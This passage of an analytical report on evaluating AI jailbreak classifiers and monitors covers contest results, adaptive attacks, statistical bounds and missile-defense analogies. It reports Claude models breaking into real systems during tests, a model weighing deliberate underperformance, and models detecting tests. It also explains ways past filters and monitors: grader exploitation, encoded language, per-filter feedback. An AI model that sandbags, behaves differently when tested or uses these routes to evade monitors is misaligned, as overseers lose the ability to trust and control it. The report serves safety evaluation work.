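Separating only the attackers from the builders isn't enough. Anthropic used outside attackers, but it chose the questions, built the grading system and decided which successful methods counted as universal. It had reasons for these decisions and published contest rules, but a company with a product to release has an interest in how each decision turns out. An outside body could choose the questions and keep some of them secret until the end. This would take more time, because outsiders need to learn the system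 and the science behind the questions.

Grading also shows why attackers and graders need to be independent. Sharma and colleagues first collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the key facts in them. A language model then counted how many of those facts appeared in an attacker's result. Some participants gained points by submitting very long answers, and others reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring attackers had mainly exploited the grader rather than the classifiers.

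Specialists would reward padding less often, but they are expensive and can't read hundreds of thousands of exchanges. A workable compromise is to have a model grade everything and people check every claimed success and a random sample of failures. The sample is needed because graders also miss successes. In the public challenge, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of all verdicts. The error rate is small, but only four people passed every level, so one wrong verdict could have changed the result noticeably.

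### Checking harmless traffic and the whole system

The test on harmless requests should use the same version and settings of the defense as the attack test. Otherwise, a developer can set the filter to refuse nearly everything during the attack test and relax it before release.

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide higher rates on some topics. The 0.38 percentage point increase for the improved classifiers was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, too few to distinguish reliably from chance. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions related to chemistry. A chemistry teacher might therefore find the product much worse than the average user does. Testers should sample ordinary traffic and, separately, harmless requests that closely resemble the forbidden ones.

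Testers should also attack the complete product, not only the classifier. One report in Anthropic's first contest seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count this as a failure of the classifier. That is fair if the claim concerns the classifier alone, but the error could still have given a user forbidden text.

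Attackers who test a working classifier can't discover that some traffic never reaches it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a risk report in which the company disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the contractor chats for 11 months. To find such gaps, somebody has to send test requests through every route into the model and confirm that the classifier responds.

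### Signs that the attack was weak

When an attack fails, testers should first check whether it works on the same model without the defense, as with fixed attack sets. Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the prompts from their contest against several versions of the system. Only about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. Ordinary safety training reduced this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

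About 84% of the attempts would have failed with no protection in place, probably because the participants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that even a model that didn't refuse no longer gave harmful answers. The fair measure of the classifiers' effect is the fall in the success rate from 16% to 0.5%, a factor of about 32. The 99.5% failure rate alone would make the classifiers seem much more effective than that. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in their automated test by first removing prompts that didn't work on an unguarded model.

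Another warning sign is a success rate that doesn't rise with the number of tries. An attacker who learns should do better with 10,000 tries than with 100, at least against a target that can be broken. If the success rate stays flat, the defense may be strong, or the attacker may not be learning from earlier tries. Testers can separate these explanations by running the same attacker on a weakened copy of the defense, such as one with a gap the builders left open on purpose. If the attacker can't find that gap in 10,000 tries, the same attacker's failure against the real defense doesn't show that the defense has no gaps.

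If people break a safeguard that an automated attacker could not, the automated attacker was too weak. The testers should then study what the people did and improve the program's search, because a low automated success rate is little evidence that a system is secure if a person can break it in an afternoon.

An attack can also be called adaptive but aim at the wrong thing. The defense JBShield looks for two warning signals in a model's internal activity. Its developers modified GCG, the standard attack program, to evade it and reported a success rate of 0% on one model. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) modified GCG three times, using the shortcomings of each version to design the next. The simpler versions didn't beat the defense consistently, but the final one succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations. Testers who stopped after their first adapted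 attack would have concluded that JBShield was sound.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement and attacked that too, with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. This is a much better test than most developers give their own defenses. But they were still testing their own defense, and their work on JBShield shows how much the next attempt can change the result.

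### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own system during 2025. The first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that it missed some attacks whose harm was visible only when the request and answer were read together. They built a classifier that evaluates both together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. The final version has two stages, like Fable 5's hacking safeguards. A probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier.

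Cunningham and colleagues tested four versions in paid contests with eight target questions. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Added computing (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100 | 0.073% |
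| One classifier that reads both sides | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The first row gives reason for caution about the 2025 result. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. In this later version of the same design, which refused less than 0.1%, participants found four attacks that got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail. They estimated that these attacks took an average of 27 hours each.

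Participants attacked the version in the last row, published in January 2026, for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no attack got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. This is the best record of the four, but the evidence that the last version is stronger than the third is weak. If the two were equally strong, testers would have found 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, so finding one would not be unusual. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the third version, which makes comparisons with the first two less exact.

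The saving in computing is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the version described in early 2025. The same post reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table suggests a smaller improvement of about a third, from the 0.073% of real traffic that the separate classifiers refused after deployment to 0.050% for the final version. The two versions in between refused less than the final one. Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests is a small drawback for a filter of this kind.

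### What a long failure to break a system can mean

The third version in the table shows most clearly how much a test's result depends on the attackers. In 569,000 queries, no contestant found a single method that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for this version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. They mention no such expert attack on the final version.

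In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that defeated deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. These included Constitutional Classifiers, against which human testers had found only one universal jailbreak in thousands of hours.

The announcement identifies Anthropic's system by its record in the 2025 public challenge and doesn't specify which generation the Institute attacked, so it isn't clear whether the January 2026 version failed. The Institute spent months developing the attack and used accounts that were exempt from bans, while Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people with less time. The result shows that the classifiers can be broken, but they may still stop a typical amateur.

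The experts succeeded with automated tools and the Institute with a new program, rather than by giving the same contestants more hours. A long run of failed attacks is therefore good evidence about attackers who resemble the testers, use similar methods and face the same version of the system, but much weaker evidence about someone with a new method. Testers can use the hours to calculate a bound on the chance of a break, but only if they assume how closely future attackers will resemble the testers.

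### Could there be a standard attack suite?

The field needs something like a standard set of attacks, which would make results easier to compare. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that developers apply consistently to the leading models. Different organizations assume different attackers, allow different numbers of tries and use different graders. The benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT have standardized important parts of the process, but comparing jailbreak rates from different companies still requires checking all of these conditions.

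Nasr and colleagues consider today's automated attacks on language models less reliable than the mathematical method that was a near-standard attack on image classifiers. The JBShield result suggests why a fixed suite of attacks would work poorly. The same program's success rate rose from 0% to 46% when Derya and Sunar gave it a goal that suited the defense, and no one can build a suite that already includes the right goal for every future defense.

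Success would also damage the suite. Developers would train against it, and a high score would then show mainly that they had done so.

Passing a suite could still be a minimum requirement before people study a defense closely. Much of the procedure around the attacks can also be standard. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of tries in advance and locking the model version, and testers could agree on the attackers' access, the grader and the sample of harmless requests too.

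Testers may also be able to standardize the attacker instead of the attacks. They could give the same AI agent a description of each defense and a fixed computing budget, and let it write its own attacks. Two companies that used the same agent, budget and grader could compare their results fairly, even though the attacks would differ. But a pass would hold only for that agent, and testers would have to repeat the test whenever a better agent became available.

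## Turning test results into estimates of protection

Even a test with a carefully built attacker produces only counts of tries, hours and successes. The people who rely on the safeguard want to know how likely it is to stop the next attack. The arithmetic for estimating that probability from the counts is simple, but it relies on strong assumptions, most of which an adaptive adversary can violate.

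### No successes in 300 tries

Suppose attackers try 300 times to get past a filter and fail every time. The filter may still have gaps. A filter that lets through one attack in 500 would pass this test slightly more than half the time.

To find out how weak the filter could be, let p be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent and p is the same for each, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

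(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 300 failures it gives a bound of about 1%. If the filter really let through more than 1% of attacks, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a success.

Some testers use a stricter convention. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, allows 2.5% for error in each direction, which raises 3/n to about 3.7/n. By that standard, five identical results in a row are too few to show that an outcome happens more than half the time, but six are enough.

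A short run of successes proves just as little. In 2025 the Pentagon objected to the film *A House of Dynamite*, in which two GMD interceptors miss, and claimed in a memo that today's interceptors had shown "100% accuracy" in tests for more than a decade. *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right* (Grego 2025) points out that there had been only three tests in the past decade. An interceptor with a 37% hit rate would still hit three times out of three about 5% of the time, so 37% is the lower bound at 95% confidence. Adding the hit of June 2014 raises that bound to 47%. The Pentagon's period also starts after the failure of July 2013, which makes the record look better than the full one. The Pentagon could fairly answer that it has repaired its interceptors since the early misses, but then the few recent tests are its only evidence.

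The rule of three holds only if future attacks arise in the same way as the test attacks. For Anthropic's Opus 5 model, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful injections in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%, but only for scenarios and attacks like those 129. Results for an older model, Opus 4.6, differed widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, all 200 injection attempts against it failed in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

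The tries also have to be independent. If attackers make 300 tries by rewording ten ideas 30 times each, and the wording makes no difference, they have effectively run ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The bound also rises when the grader misses successful attacks. A grader that catches 65% of harmful answers turns a bound of 1% into 1.5%, and one that catches only 6% turns it into 17%. The choice of grader can greatly change the measured success rate. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks written in languages that are rare in training data were counted as successful 96.0% of the time when a program looked for keywords and 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the answers.

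Missile testers have trouble getting enough comparable trials. *European GMD Mission Test Concept* (2007), a plan for testing interceptors meant for Poland, acknowledges that its flights would be too few for statistical confidence because each would test something different. Repeating one flight would give a better estimate, but only for the conditions of that flight. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, adds that an interceptor's chance of hitting varies with the geometry, the time of day, the debris and the decoys.

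AI testers can easily run thousands of trials, but more trials don't remove the assumption that future attacks will resemble those tested. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed prompt injections were no guarantee against "someone with a more sophisticated approach". The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate, but only for attacks like those already tried.

### When the attacker can keep trying

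A bound of 1% looks much worse if the opponent gets 300 tries too. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

When all 300 tries in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate per try is, by definition, the rate at which 300 tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that an opponent who also gets 300 tries will get in. To show with the same confidence that this opponent has at most a 5% chance of getting in at least once, testers would need about 17,500 failed tries in a row, or 58 times as many as the opponent gets. An automated attacker can make that many tries against a chatbot, but nobody could run that many tests with rockets.

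Attackers' measured success rate against AI models rises more slowly with repeated tries than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results for Opus 4.5 in that benchmark and for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without added safeguards.

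| Model | One try | Number of tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula assumes that every target is equally hard to break. If half the targets break on 10% of tries and the other half never break, the average success rate on one try is 5%. After 100 tries on each target, the success rate is 50%, and further tries don't raise it.

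Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built a model of this. They give each harmful request its own chance of success per try and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After N tries, the share of requests that the attacker still hasn't broken is roughly

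[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small α means that many requests are very hard, so the success rate climbs slowly. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that they use in a simulation, the average success rate is 9% on one try, nearly three quarters after 100 tries and 89% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in tries cuts the unbroken share by about 60%.

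Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for another method they tested. They also found that ranking attacks by their success on a single try can give the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of another pair of attacks reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of tries.

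Predicting much further ahead is risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that the unbroken share doesn't follow one fixed power of N. Any real test uses a finite list of requests, and after enough tries only the hardest are left, so the end of the curve depends on them. Some requests remained unbroken for about 10,000 tries, and leaving them out of the analysis makes the model look weaker than it is.

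An average over requests also assumes an attacker who doesn't care which request succeeds and doesn't look for easy ones. A thief who can choose among many companies' AI agents will start with the weakest and do better than the curve suggests. A criminal who needs one particular recipe may do better or worse, depending on how well the safeguards cover it. These curves come from attackers who retry without learning from refusals, so they understate what an attacker who does learn could do.

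A developer can make up for an imperfect filter by limiting the number of tries. If each try has a chance p of getting through, and each failed try has a chance b of getting the account closed, the attacker gets through before losing the account with probability p / [p + (1 − p)b]. With p at 1% and b at 10%, that is about 9%, compared with 95% for 300 tries with no risk of closure. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts one after another has an 85% chance of getting through.

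### Four interceptors for one missile

Repetition can help the defender too. GMD interceptors have hit in little more than half of their tests, so its operators plan to fire several at each warhead. If each has a 0.55 chance of hitting and the shots are independent, four of them stop the warhead with probability

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%.

Official claims about GMD's effectiveness are close to the results of this kind of calculation. Mostly Missile Defense's *Updated List of Claims about GMD Effectiveness* (2017) records that in March 2003, before the Pentagon had deployed any interceptors, Under Secretary of Defense Edward Aldridge told senators that effectiveness was "in the 90 percent range". He explained that operators could fire two interceptors at a target. The program had hit in five of eight attempts by then, and at that rate two independent shots would have an 86% chance of at least one hit.

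In December 2010 Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, then director of the Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee that the chance of stopping a single Iranian missile was "well in the high 90s" and would start to fall only if Iran launched more than seven at once. Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) concluded that he was probably assuming four interceptors would be fired at each missile. The United States had 30 interceptors, enough to do this for seven missiles but not for eight. If each shot independently has a 60% chance of hitting, the chance that at least one of four hits is about 97.5%.

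In October 2017, President Trump applied the number to a single interceptor, telling Fox News that American missiles could knock out a missile "97 percent of the time" and that two would make sure of it. The military's 97% referred to four interceptors, according to the Washington Post Fact Checker column *No, President Trump, U.S. missile defense does not have 97 percent success* (2017). Panda and Narang (2017), in *Deadly Overconfidence*, reproduced the 97% by giving each of the four a 57% chance of hitting. They feared that a president who believed the higher figure might attack North Korea first, expecting GMD to stop whatever missiles survived.

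Correcting the number of interceptors doesn't rescue the claim, because nobody has shown that the four shots are independent. A *common-cause failure* is one cause that makes several shots or layers fail together. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates it from ordinary misses:

chance of a kill = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ],

where c is the chance of a common failure, k the chance that one interceptor hits if there is none, and n the number of interceptors. With a 30% chance that one decoy fools all four, the result is 0.70 × 0.96, or about 67%. Firing eight raises it to just under 70%, and no number of interceptors can raise it above that.

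The 30% is invented, and the flight tests can't provide a real figure because their decoys were easy to recognize. But common failures have happened. Grego describes how a kill vehicle missed in January 2010 because workers had left out a small part. When the agency repeated the test, vibration from the kill vehicle's own thrusters upset its guidance system. Every interceptor of that type had this design fault, which the first failure had hidden. In 2013 a test under harder conditions exposed a battery problem that the agency then had to fix in all its interceptors.

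Engineers can repair faults like these once they find them, and firing two types of kill vehicle at the same warhead would guard against a fault in one type. Neither measure helps against a decoy that both types mistake for a warhead. In *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, Grego (2017) lists the ability to tell warheads from decoys among the assumptions behind even a cautious estimate, along with independent failures and simple test conditions. With a hit chance of 40% to 50% per interceptor, she calculates that a warhead would get past four interceptors 6% to 13% of the time. If North Korea fired five missiles, at least one would get through 28% to 50% of the time.

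The chance that at least one missile gets through rises with the size of the attack. Panda and Narang consider an attack of 11 missiles, which would use up all 44 planned interceptors if four were fired at each missile. If each missile has a 96% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all 11 is about 66%. A 30% chance that the same decoy works for every missile would lower this to 46%.

A single missile could use up the interceptors as well. In Wilkening's model, the defense has to fire at every object it classifies as a warhead. Suppose one warhead travels with 20 decoys, and the defense mistakes half the decoys for warheads. It then has 11 targets and needs all 44 interceptors. The defense could use a stricter test, but then it might ignore the real warhead.

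Lieutenant General Collins argues for layers that differ from one another, with sensors in many places and weapons that engage the missile at different points in its flight. In principle, this is the right answer to a common-cause failure. Suppose GMD stops 67% of warheads and a second system, with different weaknesses, stops half of the rest. Together they stop 84%, whereas adding GMD interceptors could never raise the share above 70%. But layers that look different can share a weakness. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could disrupt radar tracking across hundreds of kilometers, and an attacker could also strike the forward radars directly. Any layers that depend on those radars would then fail together.

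### Filters in a stack

The same multiplication makes stacked AI filters look very strong. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But the filters are independent only if an attack that fools one is no more likely than any other attack to fool the next.

An attacker can look for text that gets past all three filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions that an attacker could talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't decode. If all three filters are small models, one code may work against them all. Suppose 5% of attackers know such a code. The three filters together would then miss about 5.1% of attacks, roughly 50 times the original estimate.

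Nasr and colleagues tested such a stack by adding MELON to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack never succeeded against the pair, but the adaptive search, which could adjust its text to both defenses, succeeded 84% of the time. Someone who had multiplied the fixed attack's success rates against each defense would have expected almost perfect protection.

Feedback also affects how much protection a second filter adds. Suppose an attacker needs 100 tries on average to get past each of two independent filters. An attacker who can only guess at text that beats both needs about 10,000 tries. But if refusals show which filter blocked a request, the attacker can beat one filter at a time and combine the two tricks after about 200 tries, provided that the second trick doesn't stop the first from working. Developers can make this harder by giving the same refusal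 whichever filter blocked the request.

A stack of safeguards is also safer if one layer limits what the agent may do, because that limit still applies when a prompt injection gets past every filter.

### How long a break takes

A try can be anything from a single sentence to a week's work, so testers also measure how many hours a break takes. If breaks come at a constant rate, one every m hours on average, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−t/m). Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ t/3, which is the rule of three again with hours in place of tries. In Anthropic's latest contest, participants worked for about 1,700 hours without finding an attack that got all eight questions answered, so with 95% confidence the mean time to such a break is at least about 570 hours.

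They did find one vulnerability that was less complete. One success in 1,700 hours gives an estimated mean of 1,700 hours per success, but the 95% lower bound on that mean is only about 360 hours.

These figures include everybody's hours, even those of people who made no progress, so they aren't comparable with the average of 27 hours per universal jailbreak that Anthropic reported for an earlier version, which counts only successful attackers. Anthropic's kind of average is more useful to a developer who wants to know how long a talented attacker needs, while figures that include everybody's hours are better for predicting how often a crowd of attackers will produce a break.

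The assumption of a constant success rate is doubtful. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. If participants spread their 3,700 hours evenly over the week, those days contained about 2,600 hours, which gives a lower bound of roughly 880 hours per success. Four people then passed in the last two days, or about one per 260 hours. The rate had risen, probably because entrants needed several days to work through the levels. For the same reason, ten people who spend 170 hours each could find an attack that takes one person 30 hours to develop, while 170 people who spend ten hours each could not, even though both groups spend 1,700 hours in total.

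The attackers' skill and methods have to stay the same too. Davies cited a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours in the time the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The second model took about 40 times as long, but the experts had used a weakness that was already public on the first and had to invent a new attack for the second. The increase is therefore real progress against people who rely on published tricks, but it is a very imprecise measurement of how much harder the second model is to break. If each time were one random draw from a process with a constant rate, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 1,600.

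The UK AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and these drew out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Safeguards have improved unevenly. Some recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and even well-defended ones were often much weaker outside biology. More capable models weren't noticeably more resistant, and the Institute thinks resistance depends mostly on the developer's effort. It expects novices to need far longer than its experts to jailbreak a model, and it warns that getting a model to answer doesn't show that the answer is correct or that a novice could use it.

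Safe makers have long accepted that experts can open their products. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates a safe TL-30 if its door withstands 30 minutes of expert attack with common hand and power tools, counting only the time the tools are in use. For a higher rating, TRTL-30, the testers may also use cutting torches. Buyers can use the rating to estimate how long a particular kind of attack should take, and arrange for guards to arrive sooner.

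AI developers could describe their safeguards in the same way, but two differences weaken the comparison. Jailbreakers can share a written method that others can copy in minutes, as the Institute's 10-minute result shows, whereas a burglar who opens one safe still has to drill the next. Jailbreakers can also often practice from home for weeks, while a burglar has to work at the safe and make noise.

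### When somebody finds a new method

All four estimates assume that future attackers will use the same methods as the testers. Let q be the chance that an opponent has a method which the testers never tried and which always works, and let p be the success rate of everything else. The opponent's overall chance is

q + (1 − q)p.

More failed tries lower the bound on p but provide no information about q. If q is 10% and p is 1%, the total probability is 10.9%, and a million more failures with the old methods would only lower it to about 10%. An opponent with the new method needs one try instead of 300. The method may also work against every layer, and the hours earlier attackers spent are no longer a guide to how long a break will take. The Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking did much of this to classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack.

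Testers can't calculate q from a clean result, but they can look at how often new methods have broken similar safeguards. The Institute's record suggests that q is high when experts attack leading AI models. For an amateur who waits for others to publish new methods, q depends mainly on how quickly those methods leak.

Measures of cost are still useful because many opponents don't have the newest method. If a break takes 570 hours and skilled labor costs $100 an hour, an attacker has to spend about $57,000, which would deter somebody who hopes to steal $5,000 but not a government. But if the attacker can sell the method to 100 buyers, each has to pay only $570 to cover that cost.

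Developers can also use time to break to work out how quickly they need to make repairs. Suppose attackers together spend 100 hours a day on a system that takes 570 hours to break on average. They will break it after about six days on average. If the developer takes a day to close each gap, and the next break takes as long to find as the last, the system is open about 15% of the time. If repairs take a week, it is open more than half the time. The Institute argues that delay is also useful on a larger scale, because strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and companies time to prepare before criminals can cheaply get the same help elsewhere.

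These repair times are measured from when the break happens, not from when the developer learns of it. An attacker who keeps quiet and goes unnoticed can keep using the same method for months.

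## Testing monitors that watch users and AI agents

A monitor may still catch an attacker who has got past the filters, because it can examine everything a user has done over several weeks, or each step an AI agent takes in a long task. But monitors are harder to test than filters. They search mostly innocent activity for a few harmful cases, their alarms can be useful even when they come late, and they may be watching an AI system that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

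### Rare cases and false alarms

A typical monitor gives each session a suspicion score and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but produces more false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Testers therefore measure the *detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate*. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of harmless sessions, say 0.1%, triggers an alarm, and then measure the share of harmful sessions that do.

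Suppose one session in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful sessions at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 sessions it raises 0.9 true alarms on average and 100 false ones, or about 111 false alarms for each true one. In general,

false alarms per true alarm = (1 − h) × f / (h × d),

where h is the share of sessions that are harmful, f the false-alarm rate and d the detection rate. Better detection hardly helps here. Even a perfect detection rate would only lower the ratio from 111 to 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would lower it to 11.

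A service with a million sessions a day would have about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts to find nine harmful sessions a day. That might be worth the cost for stopping biological weapons, but not for stopping spam.

Developers can reduce the workload by adding a slower, more careful second stage. If it flags 1% of the first stage's false alarms and 90% of its true ones, about 1.2 false alarms remain for each true one, and the overall detection rate falls to 81%. The 1% figure is optimistic, because an innocent session that triggers the first stage will often trigger the second too.

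Anthropic ran a two-stage search of this kind on its own records in 2026, after finding that Claude models had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first stage searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious.

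That is one known incident per 120 million transcripts, which makes the search's detection rate almost impossible to estimate. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four would show with 95% confidence only that the search detects at least 47% of such incidents. But the sample wasn't random, because earlier scans had found all four. They may therefore be easier to spot than any incidents Anthropic has missed.

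Tests with a few dozen harmful cases are also imprecise. A monitor that catches 18 of 20 has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure because harmless sessions are plentiful. By the rule of three, testers need about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.001%.

### When a late alarm is still useful

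Some monitors only review activity afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls this *asynchronous* monitoring and treats it separately from measures that block an action.

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't identify it until August. That was too late to prevent the break-in, but Anthropic could still notify those affected. Anthropic also established that the same outside partner had built the tests that led to all four incidents. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

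Some situations require real-time monitoring. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming them.

Testers should therefore report the detection rate at several points, such as before the harm, within a day and within a month. A monitor that catches 40% of data thefts before the data leaves and 95% within a week protects the data poorly but is a good way to find compromised accounts.

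### Why staged misbehavior flatters a monitor

Testers seldom have enough real harmful sessions. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, they would have to search 30 million to collect 300. So they stage misbehavior by instructing a person or an AI agent to do something forbidden, or they replay recordings of past cases. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests using measurements of monitors' performance to decide how much monitoring a powerful agent needs. It notes that companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI models as monitors.

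Recordings share the weaknesses of any static attack set, and they include only misbehavior that somebody noticed. People who write staged cases tend to include the signs they already expect a monitor to look for. A staged case may also reach the forbidden act within a few steps, whereas a real agent might take one harmful step among hundreds of ordinary ones.

The choice of test cases can greatly change the result. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts in one AISI test and 23% in another with better-prepared attacks.

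A monitor may be detecting signs that a session is staged rather than signs of harm. If every staged theft takes place at an invented company with an implausibly convenient password file, the monitor can score well by flagging invented companies. Testers can check for this by staging harmless sessions in the same setting. If the monitor flags those too, its detection rate on the harmful sessions is misleading.

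Test sets also usually contain a far higher share of harmful sessions than real use does. If half the sessions in a test are harmful, 99.9% of the alarms from the monitor in the example above are true. In real use, fewer than 1% of its alarms are true, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates. A developer who reports the share of alarms that are true also has to report how common harmful sessions were in the test.

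A better test mixes staged cases into ordinary traffic without telling the people who review the alarms. This measures the whole process, including whether reviewers pay less attention after a hundred false alarms. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and the reviewers dismiss a fifth of those as false alarms, the overall detection rate is 72%.

Testers also stage opportunities for an AI system to misbehave, known as *honeypots*, to see whether it takes them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts disagree about whether this evidence is meaningful. A model may misbehave because it treated the exercise as a game, or behave well because it detected the test.

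### When the AI system can recognize a test

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests become uninformative if the system being tested can recognize them and change its behaviour in response. An AI could do this without being conscious or having desires. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers removed those that replicated quickly during test periods. The population evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time, although nobody had designed it to.

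Language models already recognize some tests. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce Claude 3.7's reasoning on a biology test whose documentation said that a high score would prevent the model's release. The model planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the exercise was probably a test of its ethics and submitted correct ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a secondhand summary of OpenAI's findings, adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test to a model.

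Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how much this matters. In their example, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never produces code with a deliberate security flaw. After release, customers use it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning here that it prefers to plant flaws once released.

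In the naive argument, misbehavior occurs at a fixed rate. If a misaligned assistant planted a flaw 1% of the time, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. After a clean result, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant chooses its rate of misbehavior, p, to suit the test. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and gains one unit from each flaw planted after release and nothing from anything else. It then maximizes its chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws it can expect to plant:

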